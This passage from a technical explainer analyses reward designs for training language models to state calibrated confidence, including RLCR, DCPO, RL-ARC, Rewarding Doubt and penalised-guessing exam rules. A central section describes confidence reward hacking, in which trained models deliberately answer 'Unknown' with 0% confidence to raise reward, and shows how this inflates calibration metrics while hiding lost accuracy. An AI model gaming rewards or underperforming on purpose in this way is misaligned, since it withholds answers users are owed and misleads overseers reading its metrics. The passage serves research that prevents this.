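Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and has 95% confidence in its right responses and 85% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 89%, which is 49 points too high. If training moves ten points of probability from wrong responses to right ones, average confidence rises to 90%, consistent with the proof. But accuracy rises to 50%, so the gap shrinks to 40 points. The proof does not account for this because it differentiates the calibration error as if accuracy were fixed. When accuracy can change, the argument fails for a squared gap. Each point of probability moved to right responses adds a full point to accuracy and at most a point to average confidence, so the shift never makes the model more overconfident.

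The correctness and Brier terms in RLCR's reward conflict when confidence is below 50%. At a given confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, as the last column of the reward table shows. The correctness term contributes 1 to this difference and the Brier term contributes 2q − 1, which is positive above 50% and negative below it. At a confidence of 20%, for example, a wrong answer has a Brier loss of 0.04 and a right answer 0.64. The correctness term outweighs the Brier term at any confidence above zero, but at 20% a right answer earns only 0.4 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under a correctness-only reward.

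The theorem can be true even when the gradients conflict. It describes the optimum, where the model gives the likeliest answer with an honest probability and no small change would improve either its accuracy or its calibration. A gradient describes the best small step from the model's current state. If a model is right half the time but reports 20% confidence, its calibration would improve if its confidence rose, but also if its accuracy fell. The combined reward favours higher accuracy overall, but its Brier term favours lower accuracy here. In a real network, the parameters that produce the confidence also produce the reasoning, so a step that corrects one may disturb the other.

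This suggests that accuracy should fall most on hard problems, where an honest model reports low confidence. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one, unless the optimiser rescales the rewards within each group. Ma and colleagues' results fit that pattern fairly well. On MATH-500, which is easy for Qwen3-8B, their RLCR version of the model scored 90.2%, against 88.0% for a GRPO version prompted to state its confidence. On AIME24, the RLCR version scored 32.8% against 40.0%. That difference is about two problems out of thirty, averaged over four attempts, but a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, also scored lower with RLCR on MATH-500, at 28.8% against 36.3%. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test, Qwen3-8B scored 26.7% with RLCR and 32.0% with GRPO.

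In other runs, the loss of accuracy ranged from negligible to serious. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics, both with RLCR and with a reward for correctness alone. RLCR's accuracy on six mathematics tests was lower by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In Damani and colleagues' mathematics runs, the difference was 0.2 points. RLCR's guarantee about the best answer evidently doesn't ensure that training reaches the same accuracy as rewarding correctness alone. No experiment has shown whether weak incentives, shared parameters or training settings cause the gap.

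### Separate rewards for separate tokens: DCPO

Ma and colleagues propose Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) as a remedy. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a special marker, then its confidence. Training uses the correctness reward for the tokens before the marker and a different reward for the confidence tokens, so it doesn't reinforce a wrong answer because the confidence beside it was suitably low. The separation is incomplete because both updates change the same network.

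The averages in the table cover five sets of competition mathematics, and all the models were asked to state their confidence.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, five sets | ECE | Accuracy, AIME24 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 25.8% | 0.534 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 40.0% | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 32.8% | 0.224 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 41.6% | 0.188 |

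DCPO's advantage over RLCR is mostly in accuracy. Its advantage over GRPO is smaller than it looks, because the GRPO model wasn't trained to state a confidence and scored 60.4% when it didn't have to give one. On the programming tests, DCPO kept GRPO's accuracy and was slightly better calibrated than RLCR. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258, which is their most direct evidence that the separation helps.

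Damani and colleagues had tried something similar, with weaker results. They took a model already trained for correctness alone and used the Brier score to train only its analysis and confidence tokens. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%, within a tenth of a point of RLCR's, but the ECE was 0.08 and the AUROC only 0.53. They suspect that the model was a poor starting point because its outputs had already become too uniform. DCPO trains both parts from the start, which may explain its better results.

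### Absolute error and the group average

DCPO's confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, rather than the Brier score. The target is the average of the answer's own mark (0 or 1) and the share of right answers among the eight responses sampled for that question. The group's share has one eighth the variance of a single mark, and Ma and colleagues found that using it made training steadier.

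Absolute error is improper for a single mark and pushes every report to 0% or 100%. When the target is the group's share of correct answers, the distortion is often small. The report with the lowest expected absolute error is the median of the target. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time, the median share in groups of eight is six out of eight, so the best report is 75%, which is close to 70%.

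But this only accounts for chance variation between attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model always solves six problems in ten, never solves the other four, and can't tell the two kinds apart. The share of correct answers in each group is then either 1 or 0. The median share is 1, so the best-scoring report is 100%, although the honest report is 60%.

The halfway target has another bias. If the model solves a problem 70% of the time and the group's share is close to that, a right answer has a target of 85% and a wrong one 35%. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right does best by reporting 85%. For a problem it solves 40% of the time, the targets are 70% and 20%, and the best report is 20%.

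Squared error would keep the steadier target and remove all these biases, because the best report under it is the target's average, which is the correctness probability in each example. Ma and colleagues' theorem about DCPO assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't cover the reward they used. Their ablations vary the target but don't compare the two losses on it. The ECE was 0.209 with the group's share alone as the target and 0.138 with the individual mark alone, though accuracy in the second case was two points lower than with the mixture.

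The biases don't seem to have done much harm in practice. Ma and colleagues report that DCPO's confidences spread over the whole scale while RLCR's clustered at the extremes, the reverse of what the optima of the two losses would suggest. But in Damani and colleagues' runs, RLCR often gave confidences between 40% and 80%. A trained model's behaviour clearly depends on more than whether its loss is proper.

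### A second confidence, and a reward for ranking

Lee and Lee's RL-ARC keeps RLCR's reward and also has the model state its confidence that its reasoning is sound. If the answer is right, RL-ARC subtracts a penalty of (a − r)², where a is the model's confidence in its answer and r is its confidence in its reasoning, so the penalty grows as the two differ. If the answer is wrong, it subtracts r², which penalizes confidence in the reasoning. Each penalty has an adjustable weight.

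On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.5% accuracy with RL-ARC, 54.8% with RLCR, and 56.9% when rewarded for correctness alone. RL-ARC's ECE was 0.18 on mathematics and 0.16 on other kinds of questions, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 for RLCR.

The added penalties make the reward improper. If both weights equal w, the best confidence in an answer with correctness probability p is p/(1 + wp(1 − p)), which is below p when p is between 0 and 1. With w = 0.5, the best confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right is 54%. The answer most likely to be right still earns the most. Training a model to report slightly too little confidence may well improve calibration on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, but it would do so by offsetting one error with another. This can't fully explain the results, because Lee and Lee got their lowest ECE on unfamiliar questions, 0.15,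 with the wrong-answer penalty alone, which leaves the best confidence in the answer at p. Perhaps a model that has just reported low confidence in its reasoning tends to report lower confidence in its answer.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, use perplexity instead of stated confidence. Perplexity measures how improbable a response is per token under the model that wrote it, and they want right responses to have lower perplexity than wrong ones to the same question. They show that GRPO, without division by the group's standard deviation, already widens the gap in average log-probability between right and wrong responses. But it gives every pair the same weight, regardless of its gap. Doubling all the gaps would improve this objective without correcting the order of any misordered pair. In their experiments, the ordering got worse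 as accuracy rose.

Their method replaces GRPO's weights with those of a logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−t/τ)), where t is the right response's lead over the wrong one and τ sets how quickly the weight falls as t grows. With τ = 0.5, a pair gets a weight of 0.12 if the right response leads by 1, and 0.88 if the wrong response leads by 1. The method also ignores right responses to which the original model gave a very low probability, since they may be right by luck. It ignores wrong responses to which the model gave a very high probability, since they may contain only a small mistake.

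For a seven-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, the chance that a right response ranked above a wrong one rose from 0.54 with GRPO to 0.79, at similar or better accuracy. Better ranking helps a system choose among several responses or decide when to abstain. But perplexity is not a probability of being right, so Wang and colleagues do not measure ECE. To show users "80%", a developer would still have to use graded answers to work out which perplexity corresponds to it.

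## Rewards that pay a model to answer wrongly on purpose

The correctness term in RLCR's reward also removes an incentive to answer wrongly. Without it, or with a confidence term that outweighs it, a model can often get a higher reward by writing an answer that is certain to be wrong and giving it 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in practice. The model doesn't need to intend this, because training makes high-reward responses more likely even when they are useless.

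### When the forecaster can choose the outcome

The proof that a proper score rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event, but a language model writes the answer whose correctness it then predicts. It can always write "Unknown" or gibberish, which the grader will mark wrong.

Suppose the reward is minus the Brier score. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports p honestly, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0 only at p = 0 and p = 1. Reaching p = 1 requires knowing the answer, but any model can reach p = 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. On every question that the model isn't certain to answer correctly, it therefore gets a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting a probability of 0. Log loss alone has the same problem, because the expected reward for an honest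 report is minus the entropy of p, which is also negative everywhere except at 0 and 1.

The model's 0% confidence in "Unknown" is accurate, because that answer has no chance of being marked right. But the score has led the model to answer wrongly on purpose.

Training can find this loophole quickly. For example, a model that gets 30% of some kind of question right and gives every answer 90% confidence scores −0.01 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one, an average of −0.57. If it happens to write "Unknown" with 0% confidence, it scores 0. That is 0.57 above the average, while a right answer is 0.56 above it, so GRPO reinforces writing "Unknown" slightly more than answering correctly. The model can also repeat "Unknown" on the next question much more easily than it can get another answer right.

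Damani and colleagues warned that training only on a proper score could lead models, especially larger ones, to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. According to Tan and colleagues, Damani's group had tried rewards that allow this exploit but had not shown it happening on practical datasets.

### How much the confidence term can weigh

Now add a reward of 1 for a right answer and give the Brier term a weight k, so that the reward is y − k(q − y)². With honest confidence, the expected reward is

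p − k·p(1 − p)

Giving up with 0% confidence earns 0. The honest attempt earns less than 0 on average when 1 − k(1 − p) is negative, which happens when p is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, giving up earns more on every question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right. With k = 4, the threshold is 75%. With k = 1, the honest attempt's expected reward is RLCR's p², which is never negative, and it is never negative for smaller k either.

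If log loss replaces the Brier term, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). The honest expected reward is

p − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of p. This is negative below p ≈ 0.648, so giving up pays even on questions that the model would get right three times in five.

The table gives the expected reward for honesty under five reward functions. Giving up earns 0 under the first four and about −0.001 under the last, because its lowest permitted confidence is slightly above 0%.

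| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Bonus, Brier × 1 | Bonus, Brier × 2 | Bonus, log loss × 1 | Bonus, log loss × 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0.18 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.37 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

With the bonus and full-weight log loss, a model can receive a lower reward for a right answer than for writing "Unknown". If it reports its true confidence of 30% and is right, its reward is only 1 + ln 0.3 = −0.20.

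These thresholds assume calibrated confidence, but most models start training overconfident. A model that is right 70% of the time but reports 90% has an expected reward of −0.06 under the bonus with log loss. It would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose, even though 70% is above the threshold.

### What makes a reward safe

Tan and colleagues study any reward that pays f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. They call such a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

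- As the stated confidence rises, the reward for a right answer rises and the reward for a wrong answer falls.
- For any given answer, honest confidence earns the highest expected reward.
- The better the model's chance of being right, the more it can expect to earn by answering honestly.

In the strict version, each of these rises and falls must be strict, and honest confidence must be the only best report. The weak version also allows ties, so it includes the correctness-only reward, which ignores confidence. The condition on rising and falling rewards is redundant because every proper score already satisfies it.

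Log loss and a heavy Brier term break the third condition, which there is a simple way to check. When the model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p). If p increases slightly, each unit of probability that moves from wrong answers to right ones adds f(p) − g(p). The model also adjusts its report, but that has no first-order effect because the old report was already the best one. The expected reward therefore rises with p as long as a right answer earns a higher reward than a wrong answer at the same stated confidence.

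The reward for a right answer, f, rises with confidence and the reward for a wrong answer, g, falls, so the gap between them is smallest at 0% confidence. A developer therefore only needs to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at 0%. Under the weighted Brier reward, a right answer there earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k must not exceed 1. Under log loss with a bonus, a right answer at 0% earns minus infinity, however large the finite bonus.

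Damani and colleagues had derived the same test for a bonus that doesn't depend on confidence. By that test, any score with a bounded gap between the two losses becomes safe with a large enough bonus. Tan and colleagues let the bonus vary with confidence, which allows more rewards. One is the Brier-log hybrid, which gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, just as in log loss, yet the reward is safe because a right answer always scores −ln(1 − q) more than a wrong one. The loophole in log loss therefore comes from its infinite penalty for being right after reporting 0%, not from its infinite penalty for being wrong after reporting 100%. Tan and colleagues also prove that averaging a quiz-style penalty over different abstention thresholds, then adding constants, generates exactly the weakly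 non-hackable rewards.

Sometimes a developer may want the model to abstain, for instance when a wrong medical answer could do harm. Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting one constant from f and another from g, chosen so that the honest expected reward falls as p rises to some threshold t and rises after it. Because the honest expected reward is lowest at t, abstaining still earns more when p is slightly above t, although they describe t as the point below which abstaining is better. If the starting point is RLCR's reward, the honest expected reward becomes (p − t)², and an abstention that the grader marks wrong earns t² at 0% confidence. Abstaining therefore earns more than answering honestly for every p below 2t. A developer who set t = 0.3 to get abstention below 30% would get it below 60%.

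### Training runs with exploitable rewards

Tan and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model. They trained it on two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and on two versions of HotpotQA, one of them modified by removing two of each question's sources at random. A question becomes harder if it loses a relevant source. They used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The table gives accuracy after training.

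| Reward | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 65.7% |
| Log loss alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bonus, log loss × 1 | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 64.7% |
| Bonus, Brier × 2 | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 65.1% |
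| Bonus, Brier × 1 | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 65.0% |
| Bonus, log loss × 0.19 | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 65.4% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 31.7% | 64.4% |

With a proper score alone, the model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset, including the easy BigMath problems, where correctness-only training reached 95%. Adding a bonus of 1 helped on some datasets but didn't make the exploitable rewards reliable. On DeepMath's easy questions, accuracy was 0.01% with log loss and equally poor with the Brier term at double weight.

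On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the Brier weight lowered accuracy by 16% of its correctness-only value on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. Log loss lowered accuracy more at every level, as its higher threshold would suggest. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model was selectively giving up on harder questions. This pattern alone is weak evidence, because a model that had become worse overall would probably also lose proportionally more on hard questions. The model's responses are stronger evidence, because by the final step of training it sometimes made no attempt and answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

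The thresholds don't predict every result. Under the double-weight Brier reward, giving up raises the expected reward only on questions that the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right, but on DeepMath the model gave almost no right answers. Its initial overconfidence may have made giving up the better-rewarded choice on questions above the threshold too. Writing "Unknown" could also have spread from hard questions to easy ones, since the same parameters produce both answers. Once every response in a group is "Unknown" with the same confidence, all the rewards are equal, and GRPO has no better response to reinforce.

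BigMath is puzzling for the opposite reason. A model trained only for correctness solved just 32% of BigMath's hard problems, yet training with the double-weight Brier reward barely reduced that figure. The 32% could be an average over some problems that the model nearly always solves and many that it almost never solves. Deliberately answering the second kind wrongly would barely lower accuracy, so the table wouldn't show it. Tan and colleagues leave for future work the question of exactly when the exploit appears.

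They also trained Qwen3-4B on DeepMath and HotpotQA-Modified, and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on HotpotQA-Modified. They report that the results largely agree with the theory.

### A safe reward can still cost accuracy

Most of the non-hackable rewards kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. The exception was the Brier-log hybrid on DeepMath, where accuracy was 33.1% instead of 53.1% on easy questions, 22.6% instead of 39.4% on medium ones, and 29.2% instead of 41.9% on hard ones. These drops are large, even though the reward gives the model no reason to answer wrongly at the optimum.

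One possible explanation is that the guarantee covers only a model that reports its confidence honestly. Under RLCR's reward, a model that reports q when its chance of being right is p has an expected reward of 2pq − q², which is negative whenever q is more than twice p. Giving up would then raise its expected reward, although lowering its confidence and continuing to try would raise it more. The hybrid makes this temporary incentive much stronger. At 99.5%, the highest confidence that Tan and colleagues allow, the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.3 under the hybrid and only 1.0 under RLCR's reward. An overconfident model might therefore learn to avoid answering before it learns to report lower confidence. No experiment tests this explanation, and formatting problems or unstable training could also be responsible.

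### The exploit improves the calibration metrics

Tan and colleagues point out that a developer could overlook a model giving up on some questions if its overall accuracy still rose during training. The usual calibration metrics improve when this happens, which would make it even harder to notice.

The invented forecaster from earlier answers fifty easy questions with 90% confidence and fifty hard ones with 30%, and is right at exactly those rates. Suppose training with the double-weight Brier reward teaches it to write "Unknown" with 0% confidence on all the hard questions.

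| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every question | 60% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Gives up on hard questions | 45% | 0.045 | 0 | 0.95 |

The Brier score falls by more than two thirds and AUROC rises sharply, but the model gives fifteen fewer right answers. A model that wrote "Unknown" every time would have a perfect Brier score and ECE. Calibration results for a model trained this way therefore mean little unless they are reported with accuracy, preferably broken down by difficulty, and a count of abstentions.

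### Making log loss safe by scaling and clipping

Log loss becomes safe if the confidence can't reach 0% and the log term has a small enough weight. With weight k, a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one at confidence q if

1 + k ln(q/(1 − q)) ≥ 0

If ε is the lowest confidence the model can report, this requires k ≤ 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε). Tan and colleagues asked their models for an integer from 0 to 100 and converted it into a probability by adding 0.5 and dividing by 101, so the lowest confidence was 1/202, or about 0.5%. They set k to 1/ln 202, about 0.19, which makes the reward safe for every confidence above 1/203. A right answer at the lowest confidence then earns 0, and a wrong one earns about −0.001. In the experiments, models trained with this reward were almost exactly as accurate as models trained on correctness alone, and they still rarely abstained.

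Clipping alone is a poor remedy because the lower the confidence a model is allowed to report, the less weight the log term can have relative to correctness. To keep the log term at full weight, a developer would have to stop the model from reporting anything below about 27%. With a floor of 5%, the weight can be at most 0.34, and with a floor of 0.1%, at most 0.14.

Reducing the weight doesn't change which confidence is best, but it lowers the penalty for every misreport, which weakens the training signal for confidence relative to the signal for correctness.

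### Rewards that lean one way

Among the safe rewards, some punish overconfidence more than underconfidence and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues place correctness-only at the overconfident end of a spectrum, RLCR's reward in the middle and the Brier-log hybrid at the underconfident end. Two families of rewards, Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, lie between the middle and the ends, and a larger k moves each of them further from the middle.

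The table shows how much expected reward a model loses when its answer has a 50% chance of being right and its reported probability is off by 20 percentage points.

| Reward | Reports 70% | Reports 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| RLCR's reward | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 |

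Every reward in the table except correctness-only is strictly proper, so honest confidence is still the best report for a model that maximises expected reward, even if it is unsure of its own chance of being right. If it can't tell whether that chance is 40% or 60%, and the two are equally likely, its expected reward is the same as if the chance were 50%, and 50% is the best report under any strictly proper score. Tan and colleagues say that a model unsure of its chance has an incentive to err in the direction that is penalised less, but this isn't correct for a model that maximises expected reward.

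Unequal penalties for reporting too high and too low can matter when a model's reports are noisy, or when training stops before the model reaches the optimum. If the reports vary by 20 points around some centre, the model does best to move that centre towards the side where the penalty is smaller.

The trained models followed the predicted order. On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B was most overconfident after correctness-only training and slightly less so with Overconfidence-1000, while RLCR's reward and the hybrid produced good calibration. The trend was similar on the other datasets and in the other models, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses were in an invalid format. But the penalties under Overconfidence-1000 are tiny in both directions, so a model that started out overconfident may have stayed that way because the reward hardly penalised it, regardless of which direction the reward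 favours.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a reward that favors overconfidence or underconfidence could help when a model is too small to be both accurate and well calibrated, or when training is difficult. The hybrid's low accuracy on DeepMath is a reason for caution about favoring underconfidence.

### Rewarding Doubt: a log score that leaves the answers alone

Training a model with a proper score and no correctness bonus does not always reduce accuracy. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a clipped log score as the entire reward. The model's accuracy on trivia questions was 63.1% both before and after training, even though such a reward should be easy to exploit by answering wrongly on purpose.

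The explanation is how they generated the training responses. The model first wrote an answer, which they then treated as a fixed part of the input, like the question. It wrote its confidence in a separate step, and the reinforcement learning algorithm updated the model only on the confidence tokens. If the model wrote "Unknown" and then reported 0%, training reinforced the 0% but not the "Unknown". This restores the assumption behind proper scores that the model can't choose the outcome it is predicting. ConfTuner's loss gives the same protection.

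Damani and colleagues name this method among those that could teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose, but that would require the reward to reach the answer tokens, and here it doesn't. Accuracy can still drift, because the answers and the confidence share parameters, but the reward doesn't push it down. For the same reason, this training can't make the answers better either.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues explain the reward as a bet in which higher confidence is a larger stake, with more to gain if the answer is right and more to lose if it is wrong. Raising the confidence from 50% to 90% adds 0.59 to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts 1.61 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected reward only if the answer has more than a 73% chance of being right. The model should keep adjusting its confidence until it matches its actual chance of being right.

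The model reported its confidence as an integer from 0 to 10, and the researchers clipped the corresponding probability to between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Their printed formula for wrong answers clips the wrong end and still gives ln 0 at full confidence, so their description in words is the better guide for reusing the method. They then rescaled the reward to between −1 and 1, and gave −3 for a response in the wrong format.

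Clipping on such a coarse scale can make the best confidence to report differ from the one nearest the true probability. A wrong answer has a log score of −6.9 with a confidence of 10 and −2.3 with a confidence of 9, while a right answer gains only 0.1 from a 10 instead of a 9. Reporting 10 is therefore worthwhile only when the answer has at least about a 98% chance of being right. An answer with a 96% chance should get a 9, although 10 is closer. Tan and colleagues prove that on a restricted scale the best report under a proper score is always one of the two permitted values on either side of the true probability, but not necessarily the nearer one. Under the Brier score, the nearer value is always best, so 10 would be the better report above 95%.

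### Results of Rewarding Doubt

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two datasets: TriviaQA, whose questions each need one answer, and QAMPARI, whose questions have several. The grader scored the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answers, and accepted any answer that scored above 0.5. Each training run took seven days on one GPU.

| Method | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC | Accuracy |
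|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's figure | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Agreement among ten sampled responses | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

On QAMPARI, ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082 and AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.695. Accuracy was 25.5% before training and 24.8% after, a difference within the margin of error.

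The classifier had a slightly lower ECE on TriviaQA. Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that their method is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But they prompted the classifier differently, asking only for an answer, and the accuracy figures show that the two methods were rating different sets of answers, so the difference in AUROC is hard to interpret.

Four other models show a similar pattern on TriviaQA.

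| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 → 0.026 | 0.677 → 0.879 | 66.6% → 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.533 → 0.148 | 0.598 → 0.907 | 41.9% → 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.362 → 0.130 | 0.582 → 0.893 | 52.4% → 52.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 → 0.092 | 0.562 → 0.865 | 66.9% → 68.3% |

Tan and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a model of the same family and size, Qwen2.5-3B, to nearly zero with log loss alone. The datasets and algorithms differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the explanation that the exploit depends on whether the reward is applied to the answer. The two larger ECE values, both for Qwen models, also show that training stopped some way from the optimum, where ECE would be close to zero.

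The training transferred unevenly to new kinds of questions. After Llama-3-8B was trained on TriviaQA, its ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and its AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, its AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but its ECE stayed at about 0.29. The model trained on single answers also did better than the original on QAMPARI (ECE of 0.178 versus 0.532), though not as well as a model trained on that task.

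SaySelf, from 2024, is an earlier example of training on a proper score without a correctness bonus. Its developers fine-tuned a model on confidence labels and also applied reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy as secondary in both SaySelf and Rewarding Doubt, and Damani and colleagues note that neither was tested on reasoning tasks. In those tasks a model works out its answer in the same response that is rewarded, so researchers who want reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning can't keep the answer fixed. They need a reward under which a right answer scores at least as high as a wrong one at every confidence, or separate rewards for the answer and the confidence, as in DCPO.

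## Penalising wrong guesses: from abstention thresholds to the Brier score

A developer can also discourage guessing without asking the model to state its confidence. The model may decline to answer, and it loses points for wrong answers, as students do in some exams. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule of this kind for testing language models. Averaging this rule over different penalties gives exactly the reward used in RLCR.

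### The exam rule

The rule has one setting, a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the preprint prints 2 by mistake). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50% and 9 at a threshold of 90%. At t = 0 there is no penalty for wrong answers, and the rule is ordinary accuracy.

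India's engineering entrance exam has penalties like these, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues go further by proposing to state the penalty in the question itself. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others. Stating it lets a single model do best under all of them by answering only when p exceeds the stated t, which they call behavioural calibration.

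An exact-match grader may reject valid answers, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also notes, and a penalty for wrong answers makes these grading errors more harmful. If the grader rejects one in ten right answers and the threshold is 90%, a model that is certain of its answer scores no better on average by giving it than by abstaining.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

When a test counts only right answers, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than declining to answer. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between training data, architectures and algorithms, so they may favour models that guess even if they never train on the benchmarks. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*,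 presents a revised version of this argument with more evidence.

Part of that evidence is a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. Deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini first. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini guessed too and became slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first test was therefore due to declining to answer rather than knowing less.

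Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer with factual errors.

They then tested whether a simple method for reducing errors would look worthwhile under different scoring rules. The model answers each question twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows scores on SimpleQA with and without this method.

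| Model | Accuracy | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method for all four models, but with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers it improved all four models' scores, whether or not the prompt stated the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised the models' scores without the method. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the method, so they would have done better to decline every question.

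These results show that accuracy can make a useful method look bad. But nobody has developed the same model under both kinds of test and compared the results, so we don't know how much of the guessing in current models comes from leaderboards.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to pretraining. Log loss pushes a model to match the distribution of its training text, including facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. They prove that if 20% of such facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model whose text probabilities are calibrated in a weak sense should get roughly 20% or more of them wrong. A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer, but its text then no longer matches the training distribution. Calibrated stated confidence avoids this trade-off, since a model can write "10%" beside a guessed birthday.

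### From many quizzes to one confidence

The penalties become very large as t approaches 1: at t = 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points. Multiplying all the scores by 1 − t keeps them small without changing when answering is better than declining. A right answer then earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and declining still earns 0, so the expected score from answering is p − t.

Suppose a model takes ten quizzes with the same question but different thresholds: 5%, 15%, 25% and so on to 95%. It gives one answer and one confidence q, which counts as answering every quiz whose threshold is below q. If it states 60%, it answers the first six. If it is right, it earns 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.75 + 0.65 + 0.55 + 0.45 = 4.2, an average of 0.42 over the ten quizzes. If it is wrong, it loses 1.8, an average of 0.18. Doubling these averages gives 0.84 and −0.36, which are RLCR's rewards for right and wrong answers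 at 60% confidence.

With every threshold from 0 to 1 instead of ten, the doubled averages are

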